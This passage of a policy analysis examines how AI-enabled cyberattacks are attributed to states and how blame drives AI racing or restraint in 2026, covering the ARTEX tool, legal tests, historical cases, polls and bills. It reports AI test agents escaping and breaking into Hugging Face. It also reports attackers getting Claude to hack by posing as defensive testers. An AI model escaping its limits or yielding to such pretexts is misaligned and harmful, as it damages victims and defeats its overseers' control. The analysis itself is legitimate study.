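The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels and helped select their targets. The court held the United States responsible for unlawfully supporting the rebels, but not for the rebels' own abuses, because it had not had effective control of the operations in which those abuses occurred. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, overall control,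 for organised armed groups. The International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007.

If France's evidence is right, Iran is plainly responsible, because Shahid Kaveh is part of the IRGC and the IRGC is part of the Iranian state. France would not need to find an order from Tehran. Cases with private hackers are much harder. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that QTFY worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. This is strong evidence of a connection, but an agency can buy stolen files without having ordered the theft.

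The same distinction applies to a September 2026 advisory in which the US accused Chinese AI companies of copying the abilities of American models. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes the advisory as saying they did so "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is much less than instruction or control, so the advisory did not claim the copying was an act of the Chinese state.

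An accident at a private AI laboratory would not normally count as an act of a state either. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a Chinese company, China would not have been responsible for the break-in unless its government had instructed the company or controlled the operation. China might still have had a duty to help stop the attack once its government knew about it, though governments disagree about how far such a duty extends to hacking.

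A victim state may answer an unlawful act with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be illegal, such as disabling the attacker's servers. According to the commission's commentary, a state that does this relies on its own judgement at its own risk, since countermeasures against the wrong country are themselves unlawful.

### Four questions about ARTEX

In the autumn of 2026, many headlines described attacks with a Chinese hacking tool called ARTEX. It is a framework for testing a network's defences by attacking it. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. To judge whether China was responsible for an ARTEX attack, investigators have to establish separately who made the model, who wrote the tool, who ran it, and whether a government ordered the attack.

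ARTEX has no model of its own, but it can connect to American models, such as Claude and GPT, as well as Chinese ones. The Vanguard USA (2026) quotes an FBI alert of 13 November as saying that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the attackers' machines. The FBI attributed this to the models being capable and cheap, and having no observable guardrails when a user presents an attack as a test. Those advantages would appeal to a criminal in any country, so the use of DeepSeek is weak evidence of the attacker's nationality, like the foreign-language comments in the earlier Bayesian example.

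The tool's author is easier to identify. A developer calling himself Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. The news site The Record identified him as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. He removed the code on 8 October, after reports of abuse, but other people had already copied it. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that he denied involvement in the attacks and said he had meant the tool only for authorised testing.

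In October, ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, described ARTEX as a personal project of one of its product leads, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*. In November the company claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a professional version. Microsoft does not connect ThreatBook with the attacks. People can reasonably criticise Li for releasing a powerful attack tool to everyone, and ThreatBook for selling a version after the abuse was known, but neither act shows that they took part in any particular break-in.

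The operators were a varied group.

| Attack | Who investigators think ran it | What this is based on |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks, exposing data on about 67,000 people | A Chinese speaker, probably an individual after money | Messages in Chinese; the choice of tool and models |
| ConnectWise, an American IT company, and its customers | Storm-0940, a group "aligned" with the Chinese state | Microsoft's tracking of the group since 2021 |
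| More than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries | Vapor Panda, a China-linked espionage group | Known malware, servers and targets; instructions in Chinese |
| More than 90 organisations, with about 8.2 million stolen records | A South Korean gang | Police arrested seven suspects |

iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) is the source for the gang in the last row. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) adds North Korean state groups to the list of users. So South Koreans, North Koreans and Chinese speakers have all used a Chinese engineer's tool to attack people.

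This weakens part of the case in the first row. The security company CrowdStrike had only "moderate" confidence that the bank attacker spoke Chinese, and ABC Color's *China niega conocer ciberataque a bancos surcoreanos y pide cooperación en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that one of CrowdStrike's reasons was the use of ARTEX itself. The messages in Chinese are better evidence, because the operator presumably wrote them. The models are mixed evidence, because TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) says the attacker mainly used DeepSeek, which is Chinese, but also ran Claude Code and Grok, which are American. CrowdStrike did not accuse the Chinese government of these attacks, but China's foreign ministry responded to its report by objecting to "false information for political purposes".

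The evidence against Vapor Panda is much stronger. CrowdStrike has followed the group since 2021, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that the company has studied the group's servers, malware and targets. The attackers installed a backdoor called BloodAlchemy at nine organisations. Transcripts show a person giving the AI agents instructions in Chinese, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*. The targets included foreign ministries, defence companies and think tanks, whose secrets are more useful to a government than to an ordinary thief.

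None of these accounts of the attacks by Vapor Panda or Storm-0940 includes evidence of an order from a Chinese official. The groups' targets and long histories make a government customer quite likely, but the published evidence doesn't establish what any agency asked for or controlled. Classified files may contain evidence that does. Under the legal test, a foreign government would need that evidence to attribute the attacks to China, unless it could show that the hackers belonged to a state body.

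### How cautious findings become accusations

Security companies use terms that outsiders easily misread. A company that calls a group "China-nexus" is claiming some connection with China, and "aligned" suggests that a group serves the state's interests. Neither term necessarily means that an official gave an order. Microsoft also names groups after weather. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft confirms China link to SharePoint hacks* (2025) explains that "Typhoon" means China and "Storm" means a group still in development, so Storm-0940 is a group that Microsoft has not finished identifying.

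Much of this caution disappeared as people repeated the findings. Microsoft wrote of a "China-state aligned" group. ConnectWise, the victim, wrote that "it appears" such a group was responsible, as The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) opens by stating that a "Chinese nation-state actor was responsible". Security companies sometimes drop the caution from their own findings. CrowdStrike's written report called Vapor Panda a China-nexus group, but the CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers called it a "nation-state threat actor" in an interview.

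The FBI was more careful, blaming "a variety of malicious cyber actors" in its alert. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026) points out that the alert named no government. The description was accurate because the tool had so many users. It also spared the administration a quarrel with Beijing days before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, though there is no evidence that this influenced the wording.

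Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, did the opposite on 12 November. Speaking about the French refrigerators, he said, "That was a Chinese model", and called Iranians using a Chinese model "probably the worst of all worlds", according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. He named the Iranians as the operators, but used the attack to warn that Chinese models are dangerous because they lack guardrails.

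Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* quotes a Chinese professor who objected that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence. Bessent's speech did not include any, though a Chinese state newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so. France's published case was about the Iranian unit. If Bessent was right about the model, its developer might deserve some blame for weak safeguards, but the attack would still not be an act of the Chinese state.

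### Russian comments and a Chinese state group

Google was more restrained in describing an attack system it calls exploit_agent. The system compares software before and after a security update, identifies the weakness the update fixed, and attacks computers that have not installed the update. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's analysts believe no human took part in any stage of the intrusion.

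The evidence about the hackers was Russian-language comments in the code, including a note on where to put access keys. Google concluded that the hackers spoke Russian but did not name a group or a state. Millions of people outside Russia speak Russian, and Russia has many criminals who don't work for its government. Data on the hackers' server showed that they had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites, which doesn't point clearly to either spies or thieves.

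The security company Kaspersky had somewhat more evidence but drew a similarly limited conclusion about attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. It found Chinese comments in the scripts behind the attacks. The attackers also used a Chinese internet service and restarted their server mostly during business hours in UTC+8, a time zone that covers China but also Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines. Kaspersky concluded that the operator probably spoke Chinese and did not link the attacks to a known group.

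In November 2025, Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, for a hacking campaign that used its model Claude. Anthropic said it had stopped the campaign, which was aimed at about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Paul Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack* (2025) summarises Anthropic's findings that the hackers got Claude to help by telling it that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and that Claude did 80–90% of the work on its own. The Independent's *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China* reports that the hackers succeeded in only a small number of cases.

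Anthropic had evidence that Google lacked in the exploit_agent case, because the hackers had used accounts on Anthropic's own service. It had their instructions to Claude and records of how they used it, but it published very little of this. Security researchers complained that the report contained none of the technical details, such as network addresses and samples of malicious code, that other defenders normally use to check a claim and search their own systems. The report also did not explain how Anthropic had connected the group to the Chinese state. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-weight models out of existence.

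The complaint about evidence is stronger than the one about motive. A company can have a commercial interest in an accusation and still be right, and Anthropic may have withheld details to protect its methods. But readers who can't examine the evidence have to rely on the company's reputation. They can trust that hackers misused Claude, because that was embarrassing to admit. They have less reason to trust the claim that a foreign government sponsored the hackers, since being outwitted by a state is less embarrassing than being outwitted by a few criminals.

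GTG-1002 also shows that a model's country of origin is weak evidence of who ordered an attack. The model was American, but the suspected sponsor was Chinese.

Lee argues that attackers who use Chinese models are harder to trace because the models' developers do not report misuse (though with an open-weight model they may have nothing to report). If Lee is right, AI developers will tend to accuse attackers who use American models, and investigators of other attacks will have to rely on weaker clues.

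### The *Maine*, the anthrax letters and COVID-19

Americans have blamed foreign states too early or too conveniently before. Three such cases had very different consequences.

On 15 February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour, killing about 260 men. Cuba was then a Spanish colony in revolt. The next day Theodore Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the navy, wrote privately that he believed Spanish "dirty treachery" had sunk the ship, though nobody would ever find out for certain. In March a naval court of inquiry found that a mine under the ship had set off its ammunition. The court did not say who had laid it. Spanish investigators thought the explosion had started inside the ship.

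Later reviews disagreed. In 1911 a second American board examined the raised wreck and again blamed a mine, but put it in a different place. In 1976 a study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the cause was most likely internal, probably a fire in a coal bunker next to the ammunition. A study for *National Geographic* in the late 1990s found that either a fire or a mine could have done it. The accusation against Spain was therefore unproven, though it could have been true.

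The United States went to war with Spain in April 1898, and the explosion of the *Maine* made the war more popular and harder to avoid. Spain's brutal treatment of Cuban civilians had also angered Americans for years, and American politicians and businesses had their own interests in the island. President McKinley's case to Congress did not depend on Spanish guilt, because he argued that the explosion, whatever its exterior cause, proved that conditions in Cuba were intolerable. If the court had found an accident, war might have come later or not at all, but nobody can prove this.

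The second case began a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when someone started posting letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The letters praised Allah and threatened America. On 18 October Senator John McCain said on television that some of the anthrax might have come from Iraq. A week later ABC News reported, citing anonymous sources, that the anthrax contained bentonite, an additive associated with Iraq's weapons programme. The White House disputed this, and tests found no bentonite.

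The anthrax was a strain that American laboratories used. The FBI first pursued the wrong American scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government later paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. Some doubt about his guilt remains, because a National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. No good evidence links Iraq to the letters.

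The early claims did not lead directly to the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The Bush administration argued for it mainly by citing Iraq's supposed weapons and ties to terrorists, and did not officially claim that Iraq had sent the letters. But the letters made that argument more frightening, even though the evidence tying them to Iraq had not held up. When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the UN in February 2003, he held up a small vial and reminded his audience how little anthrax had shut down the Senate.

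In the COVID-19 case, blaming a foreign state was more a way to deflect blame than a factual error. In April 2020 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee sent candidates a 57-page memo by the strategist Brett O'Donnell, which Politico published. O'Donnell advised them, "Don't defend Trump, other than the China Travel Ban – attack China." He told them to say that China had caused the pandemic by covering it up, that Democrats were soft on China, and that Republicans would push for sanctions. The accusation against China was partly true, because Chinese officials had suppressed early warnings, but it also let candidates avoid talking about the American response.

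The memo probably changed little. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 66% in March 2020 to 73% in July, but it had already been rising for two years. Trump was blaming China with or without the memo. Bills to punish China over the virus did not become law. Missouri sued China and won a default judgment of about $24 billion in 2025, but will struggle to collect it. Blaming China did not win Trump the 2020 election. This blame may have done more harm by making it harder for the two countries to investigate the origin of the virus together, although China had its own reasons to obstruct that.

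These three cases suggest that an accusation is most dangerous when leaders or the public already want to act against the accused country. They don't show how often false accusations lead to conflict, since people remember the *Maine* for the war that followed.

### Public support for retaliation

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of attribution better than historical cases can, because researchers describe the same attack to different people and vary the information about the culprit. In *Warring from the Virtual to the Real*, Sarah Kreps and Debak Das (2017) asked Americans how their country should respond to various cyberattacks. Support for airstrikes was far higher when the attack had killed Americans than when it had caused economic damage. Support also rose when both political parties accepted the attribution, by a smaller amount but across a wider range of responses.

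Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin (2023) varied certainty more directly in *Responding to Uncertainty*. They described attacks that differed in means, damage and how confident the government was about the attacker. People were more willing to retaliate when the attribution was certain. Doubt about the attacker therefore restrains the public somewhat, at least when people are told about it.

Public support for retaliation may depend more on whether people died than on certainty about who was responsible. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed about 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television news reports of attacks on infrastructure. Only cyberattacks that killed people produced strong support for military retaliation, and anger explained that support more than fear did. The public seems fairly patient when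 nobody dies. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to use force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack, even when the damage was the same.

These experiments tell people how certain the attribution is, but in a real crisis people might hear a minister's firm accusation and never learn that analysts had only moderate confidence. Real attacks with no named culprit also differ from those in the experiments because people can supply their own suspect, as many did after the November outages. The studies measure what the public would support, but leaders can act without that support or decline to act despite it.

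Applying these findings to an AI disaster is an inference. But deaths would make people angrier while investigators still had only weak evidence, and if the real cause were a test that had escaped control, there would be no enemy to retaliate against.

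## When blame leads to racing and when to restraint

Besides retaliating abroad, a government can respond to an AI disaster by changing how fast its own AI developers work. If it blames a rival state, it has a reason to race, by speeding up AI development or loosening safeguards to stay ahead. It has more reason for restraint if it blames a domestic company, which means slowing, limiting or setting conditions on AI development for safety.

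This expectation depends on three steps. Somebody names a culprit, that culprit suggests a remedy, and organised interests push the remedy until a government or company adopts it. The process can stop at any point. After the ground stop of November 2026, the Trump administration blamed old equipment and asked for $50 billion to replace it, but Congress did not approve the request.

The steps can also happen in reverse. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that advocates often have a solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies doing this with the rivalry between the United States and China. In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data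 of millions of Facebook users. The failure was his own company's, but he warned them that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful AI models would "let China take the lead on AI".

Transformer acknowledges that some of these people sincerely fear China. The publication has its own interest, since its main funder supports work on catastrophic risks. But its examples are good evidence that companies were using the race as an argument against regulation long before any AI agent broke into Hugging Face.

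### The usual remedies and their exceptions

The table below gives the remedy people usually propose for each culprit, its likely effect on the pace of AI development, and a way that effect could turn out differently.

| Culprit | Usual remedy | Likely effect on pace | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Compulsory tests and audits; damages | Slower | An order to fix its network security could leave the company training models as fast as before |
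| Deployer | Human approval for risky actions; damages | Slower adoption, little change in development | Customers could cancel so many contracts that developers have less money for new models |
| User | Prosecution; identity checks | Little change | Deaths caused with an open-weight model could lead to a ban on releasing such models |
| Rival state | Sanctions; export controls on chips; money for domestic AI | Faster at home | The two governments could negotiate limits, as the United States and China did for hacking in 2015 |
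| The technology | A pause or ban | Slower | Officials could decide that they need more advanced AI to defend the country |

No AI disaster has tested these effects, so they are inferences from what each remedy would require developers to do.

How much a company suffers after an incident doesn't determine how much AI development slows. If the public believes that nobody could have controlled an agent, the developer may escape blame, but the same belief is a reason to stop every developer from building such agents. If the public blames poor security, the developer may have to pay damages and dismiss managers, but it can then repair its network and go on training models at the same speed. In the dispute over calling OpenAI's agents "rogue", critics who insist that the break-in was an ordinary security failure may therefore be supporting a remedy that hurts OpenAI less in the long run.

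### A model of a leader's choice

Suppose a leader doesn't know whether a rival state or a domestic company caused a disaster and has to choose between racing and restraint. In a simple model, invented for illustration, the leader races if

qR + B > (1 − q)H

Here q is the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival caused the incident. R is the gain from racing if the rival caused it, and H is the harm from racing if the fault was domestic. B is the political benefit of avoiding blame, which the leader gets from racing in either case because racing directs attention abroad.

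Solving for q shows how sure the leader has to be before racing: q must exceed (H − B) / (R + H).

| R | H | B | q must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0.57 |

With the same evidence, a leader who sees an even chance that the rival is guilty would choose restraint in the first row but race in the second. In the third row, the political benefit is so large that even a slight suspicion is enough for the leader to race.

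The earlier Bayes' rule example shows how much the timing of evidence could matter. After investigators found foreign-language comments in the intruder's code, the probability of a hostile state was 0.37. That is just below the threshold in the second row, where B is 2, but it would justify racing if B were 3. Once a developer found a match in its own logs, the probability fell to 0.03, and B would have to be above 5.7 to justify racing. A leader who acted on the comments alone might have trouble reversing the decision, because companies would already have contracts and investors would have committed money.

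Leaders may also overestimate B, since executives in Miller and Reeves's experiments lost more support by deflecting blame than by accepting it. If voters want restraint, B can even be negative.

The model leaves out a good deal:

- A leader can combine the two policies, for example by paying for more data centres and also requiring safety tests.
- The rival may respond by racing too, which would reduce the gain and make everyone less safe.
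- Legislators, courts and companies make some of the decisions.
- A leader who wants the political benefit has a motive to overestimate the rival's guilt, so q and B are not independent.
- Racing may appeal to a leader whoever caused the disaster.

### What racing would gain

The gain from racing is hard to estimate. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice." He argues that this makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows development considerably, and a country is safer if it races without safeguards, and he rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. An unregulated race could make it easier for everyone, including the country's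 enemies, to run disinformation campaigns or build biological weapons. These doubts apply to any claim that a country benefits from going faster, including the model's R, which covers only the gain when the rival is guilty.

His argument about lasting leads is persuasive but incomplete. A small gap in test scores can hide a larger gap in what systems can do, and even a brief lead could matter a great deal if the leader's AI speeds up research on its next model. His case that rules help innovation relies largely on research about environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to AI.

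Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that the race matters but argues that safety rules would barely reduce America's lead. It estimates that requiring large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report serious problems would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. If American companies have ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones, they could still train a model about 9.8 times as large under these rules. Selling advanced chips to China could reduce the American advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold, so a leader who wants to win should worry much more about chip sales than about safety tests.

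These figures are rough and cover only modest rules. A country that unilaterally stopped training powerful models would lose far more of its lead, which is why most people who want a pause want an international one. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a leader can choose a good deal of restraint without weakening the country's position much.

### Pauses at OpenAI and the open-weight campaign

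OpenAI's pauses are the clearest case of restraint caused by the Hugging Face break-in. The company had been much less cautious in early July, when it restarted its tests despite earlier warnings. Blame may have contributed to the change, but by August OpenAI also knew much more about what its agents had done.

The pauses did not become a general slowdown. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its competitors, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

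*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how other companies used the break-in to campaign for protecting open-weight models. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's admission, many companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter urging the US government not to ban such models. OpenAI and Google signed it later. On 27 July dozens of companies led by Nvidia announced an Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open tools for cyber defence.

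Nvidia argued that Hugging Face had needed an open-weight model to investigate the attack because commercial models refused to help. This is an advantage of open-weight models, though developers could also solve the problem by giving trusted investigators less restricted access to commercial ones. AI safety advocates worry that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that nobody can recall it once others have downloaded it. According to Perrigo, many people think open-weight models are three to six months behind the best commercial ones. If so, anyone could soon run a model as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

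Anthropic did not join the alliance. Amodei said he had never wanted a ban on open-weight models, but he called for the government to test every model above a certain level of ability before release, whether open or closed. Both companies' positions fit their businesses, though that doesn't make either argument wrong. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones and might benefit if free competitors had to pass a test.

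The companies were responding to a threat that predated OpenAI's admission. Axios had reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models. Both sides then drew new arguments from the break-in, even though OpenAI's closed models had carried it out. So the people who tried to shape the remedy were partly continuing an existing dispute over models that had not taken part in the attack.

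### Trump's refusal to slow down

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei called for one. Speaking to journalists in Ireland, he acknowledged that some guardrails might be possible, but said "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins".

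Trump was not blaming China for the break-in. OpenAI had admitted that the agents were its own, so q was close to zero, and the model predicts that a leader in that position will race only if B is larger than H. His remark about things that won't happen suggests that he thought H was small. But he also believed that leading China was worthwhile no matter who had attacked Hugging Face, and the model has no term for that. A better version would add a fixed gain, G:

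G + qR + B > (1 − q)H

When q is zero, the leader races if G + B is larger than H. A leader who already believes in the race therefore doesn't need a foreign culprit, although finding one would strengthen the case for racing.

The administration held this view before the break-in. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's position on 24 June. *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) appeared on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility.

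In November Bessent told the television channel CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. He concluded that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. His claim about the attacks was false, because American models had attacked Hugging Face and some of the hackers who used the ARTEX tool also ran American models. In June he already wanted the United States to stay ahead, so the attacks only gave him a new argument for it.

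### The accord and the bills in Congress

Trump did accept a mild form of restraint. On 29 September he and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies promise to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, give an internal team the power to check these controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to supervise the rest. They also promise to keep their models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways. The summer's incidents probably influenced that wording, since it fits them closely.

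The accord is voluntary, and it does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. A company could keep every promise in it while training new models as fast as it could afford to. The accord was therefore easy to reconcile with Trump's refusal to slow down.

Congress was slower. In mid-September, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The House still recessed until November. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident.

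The AI Kill Switch Act is the bill most clearly connected with the break-in. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's admission. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems after an incident. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. The bill would cover systems that required more than $100 million of computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

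A law proposed in response to an incident doesn't necessarily address what went wrong. The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and most of them ran on an unreleased prototype.

Other proposals already existed, including the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of advanced AI that grew out of a draft from June. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, began rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive and companies would have to report more incidents. The summer's events may have influenced her, but so may the elections of 3 November, in which Democrats won majorities in both chambers.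 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she might go ahead without her Republican co-author.

A bipartisan group in the House also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of future incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. By the end of November, none of these bills had become law.

Congress also considered tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips in data centres abroad. These measures could help the United States win a race, but little of the support for them came from the AI incidents. Lau and colleagues attribute the push in Congress mainly to a scandal involving suspected Chinese espionage and the chipmaker Nvidia.

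### Talks with China

Trump competed with China while negotiating with it. In September he and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November.

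Such a channel could keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese bank, the Chinese government could ask the US government what had happened before retaliating. But the US government could give a useful answer only if it knew what had happened, and OpenAI didn't realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended.

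Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as saying that Xi wanted the countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. He also promised to keep pushing for new data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent insisted the military agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

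The break-in at Hugging Face can't explain all of this. Before it happened, Transformer had cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the United States and China were considering official talks on AI. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the promise in Shenzhen extended an older one.

The "joint guardrails" were more of a change for Trump, who had long said that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he was under pressure from the November outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. His party had also just lost the midterm elections. It isn't possible to tell how much each of these events, or the summer's incidents, contributed to the announcement.

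### The 2015 cyber agreement

The United States and China have previously reached an agreement on hacking after a public accusation. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant traced years of data theft from American companies to a unit of the Chinese army. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five of the unit's officers. In August 2015, a few weeks before Xi Jinping was due to visit Washington, American officials told reporters that they were preparing sanctions. On 25 September Xi and President Obama announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets for commercial advantage, though they did not promise to stop ordinary spying.

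People disagree about how much the agreement changed. The security company FireEye reported in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by the spring of 2016. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye suggested several causes, including Xi's reform of the army, public exposure of the hackers and pressure from the US government. So the accusations may have helped reduce the break-ins even if the agreement did not.

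CrowdStrike, another security company, was more sceptical. In October 2015 it reported that hackers connected with the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and drug companies within a day of the announcement. In 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said that China was violating the agreement. The agreement may have restrained the hackers for a while, or they may only have become harder to detect.

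The 2015 case shows that a government can accuse a rival and then negotiate with it, but it is weaker evidence that the same would happen after an AI disaster. The American accusation rested on years of evidence, and China could give up commercial theft without giving up its other spying. A country that agreed to slow its AI development might think it was giving up far more, and its rival would find it harder to verify that it had complied.

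### The autumn polls

Trump's refusal to slow down conflicted with what most Americans told pollsters. The table shows results from four polls of American adults. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports an online Reuters/Ipsos poll, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a CBS/YouGov poll. The other two polls come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which reports an AP-NORC survey.

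| Poll | Sample or date | What it asked, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 people, ending 20 September; margin of error 3 points | Is it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, or to stay ahead of the rest of the world? | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Same poll | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| CBS/YouGov | 2,051 people, 16–18 September; margin of error 2.5 points | How fast should AI develop, and should the US develop it faster than China? | Most want to slow it but not stop it; most want to outpace China |
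| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% yes, 9% no |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |

Reuters/Ipsos made people choose between safety and staying ahead, while CBS let them support both a slower pace and a lead over China, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Someone can want both without contradiction, for example if they hope China will slow down too. The AP-NORC survey supports this reading, as about eight in ten people considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. A politician can therefore quote a majority for either policy, but safety seems to come first when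 people compare the two.

This preference predates the break-in at Hugging Face. In a May 2025 survey reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower. That survey worded its question differently, so the figures don't show a decline. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of people who thought AI was harming society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change within the margin of error. The Quinnipiac University Poll found little change since March in how many people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

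Even after the break-in, people worried more about misuse than about misalignment. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents harming it. If that reflects whom they would suspect after a disaster, many would suspect a criminal or a hostile state before they considered an AI that had escaped from a test.

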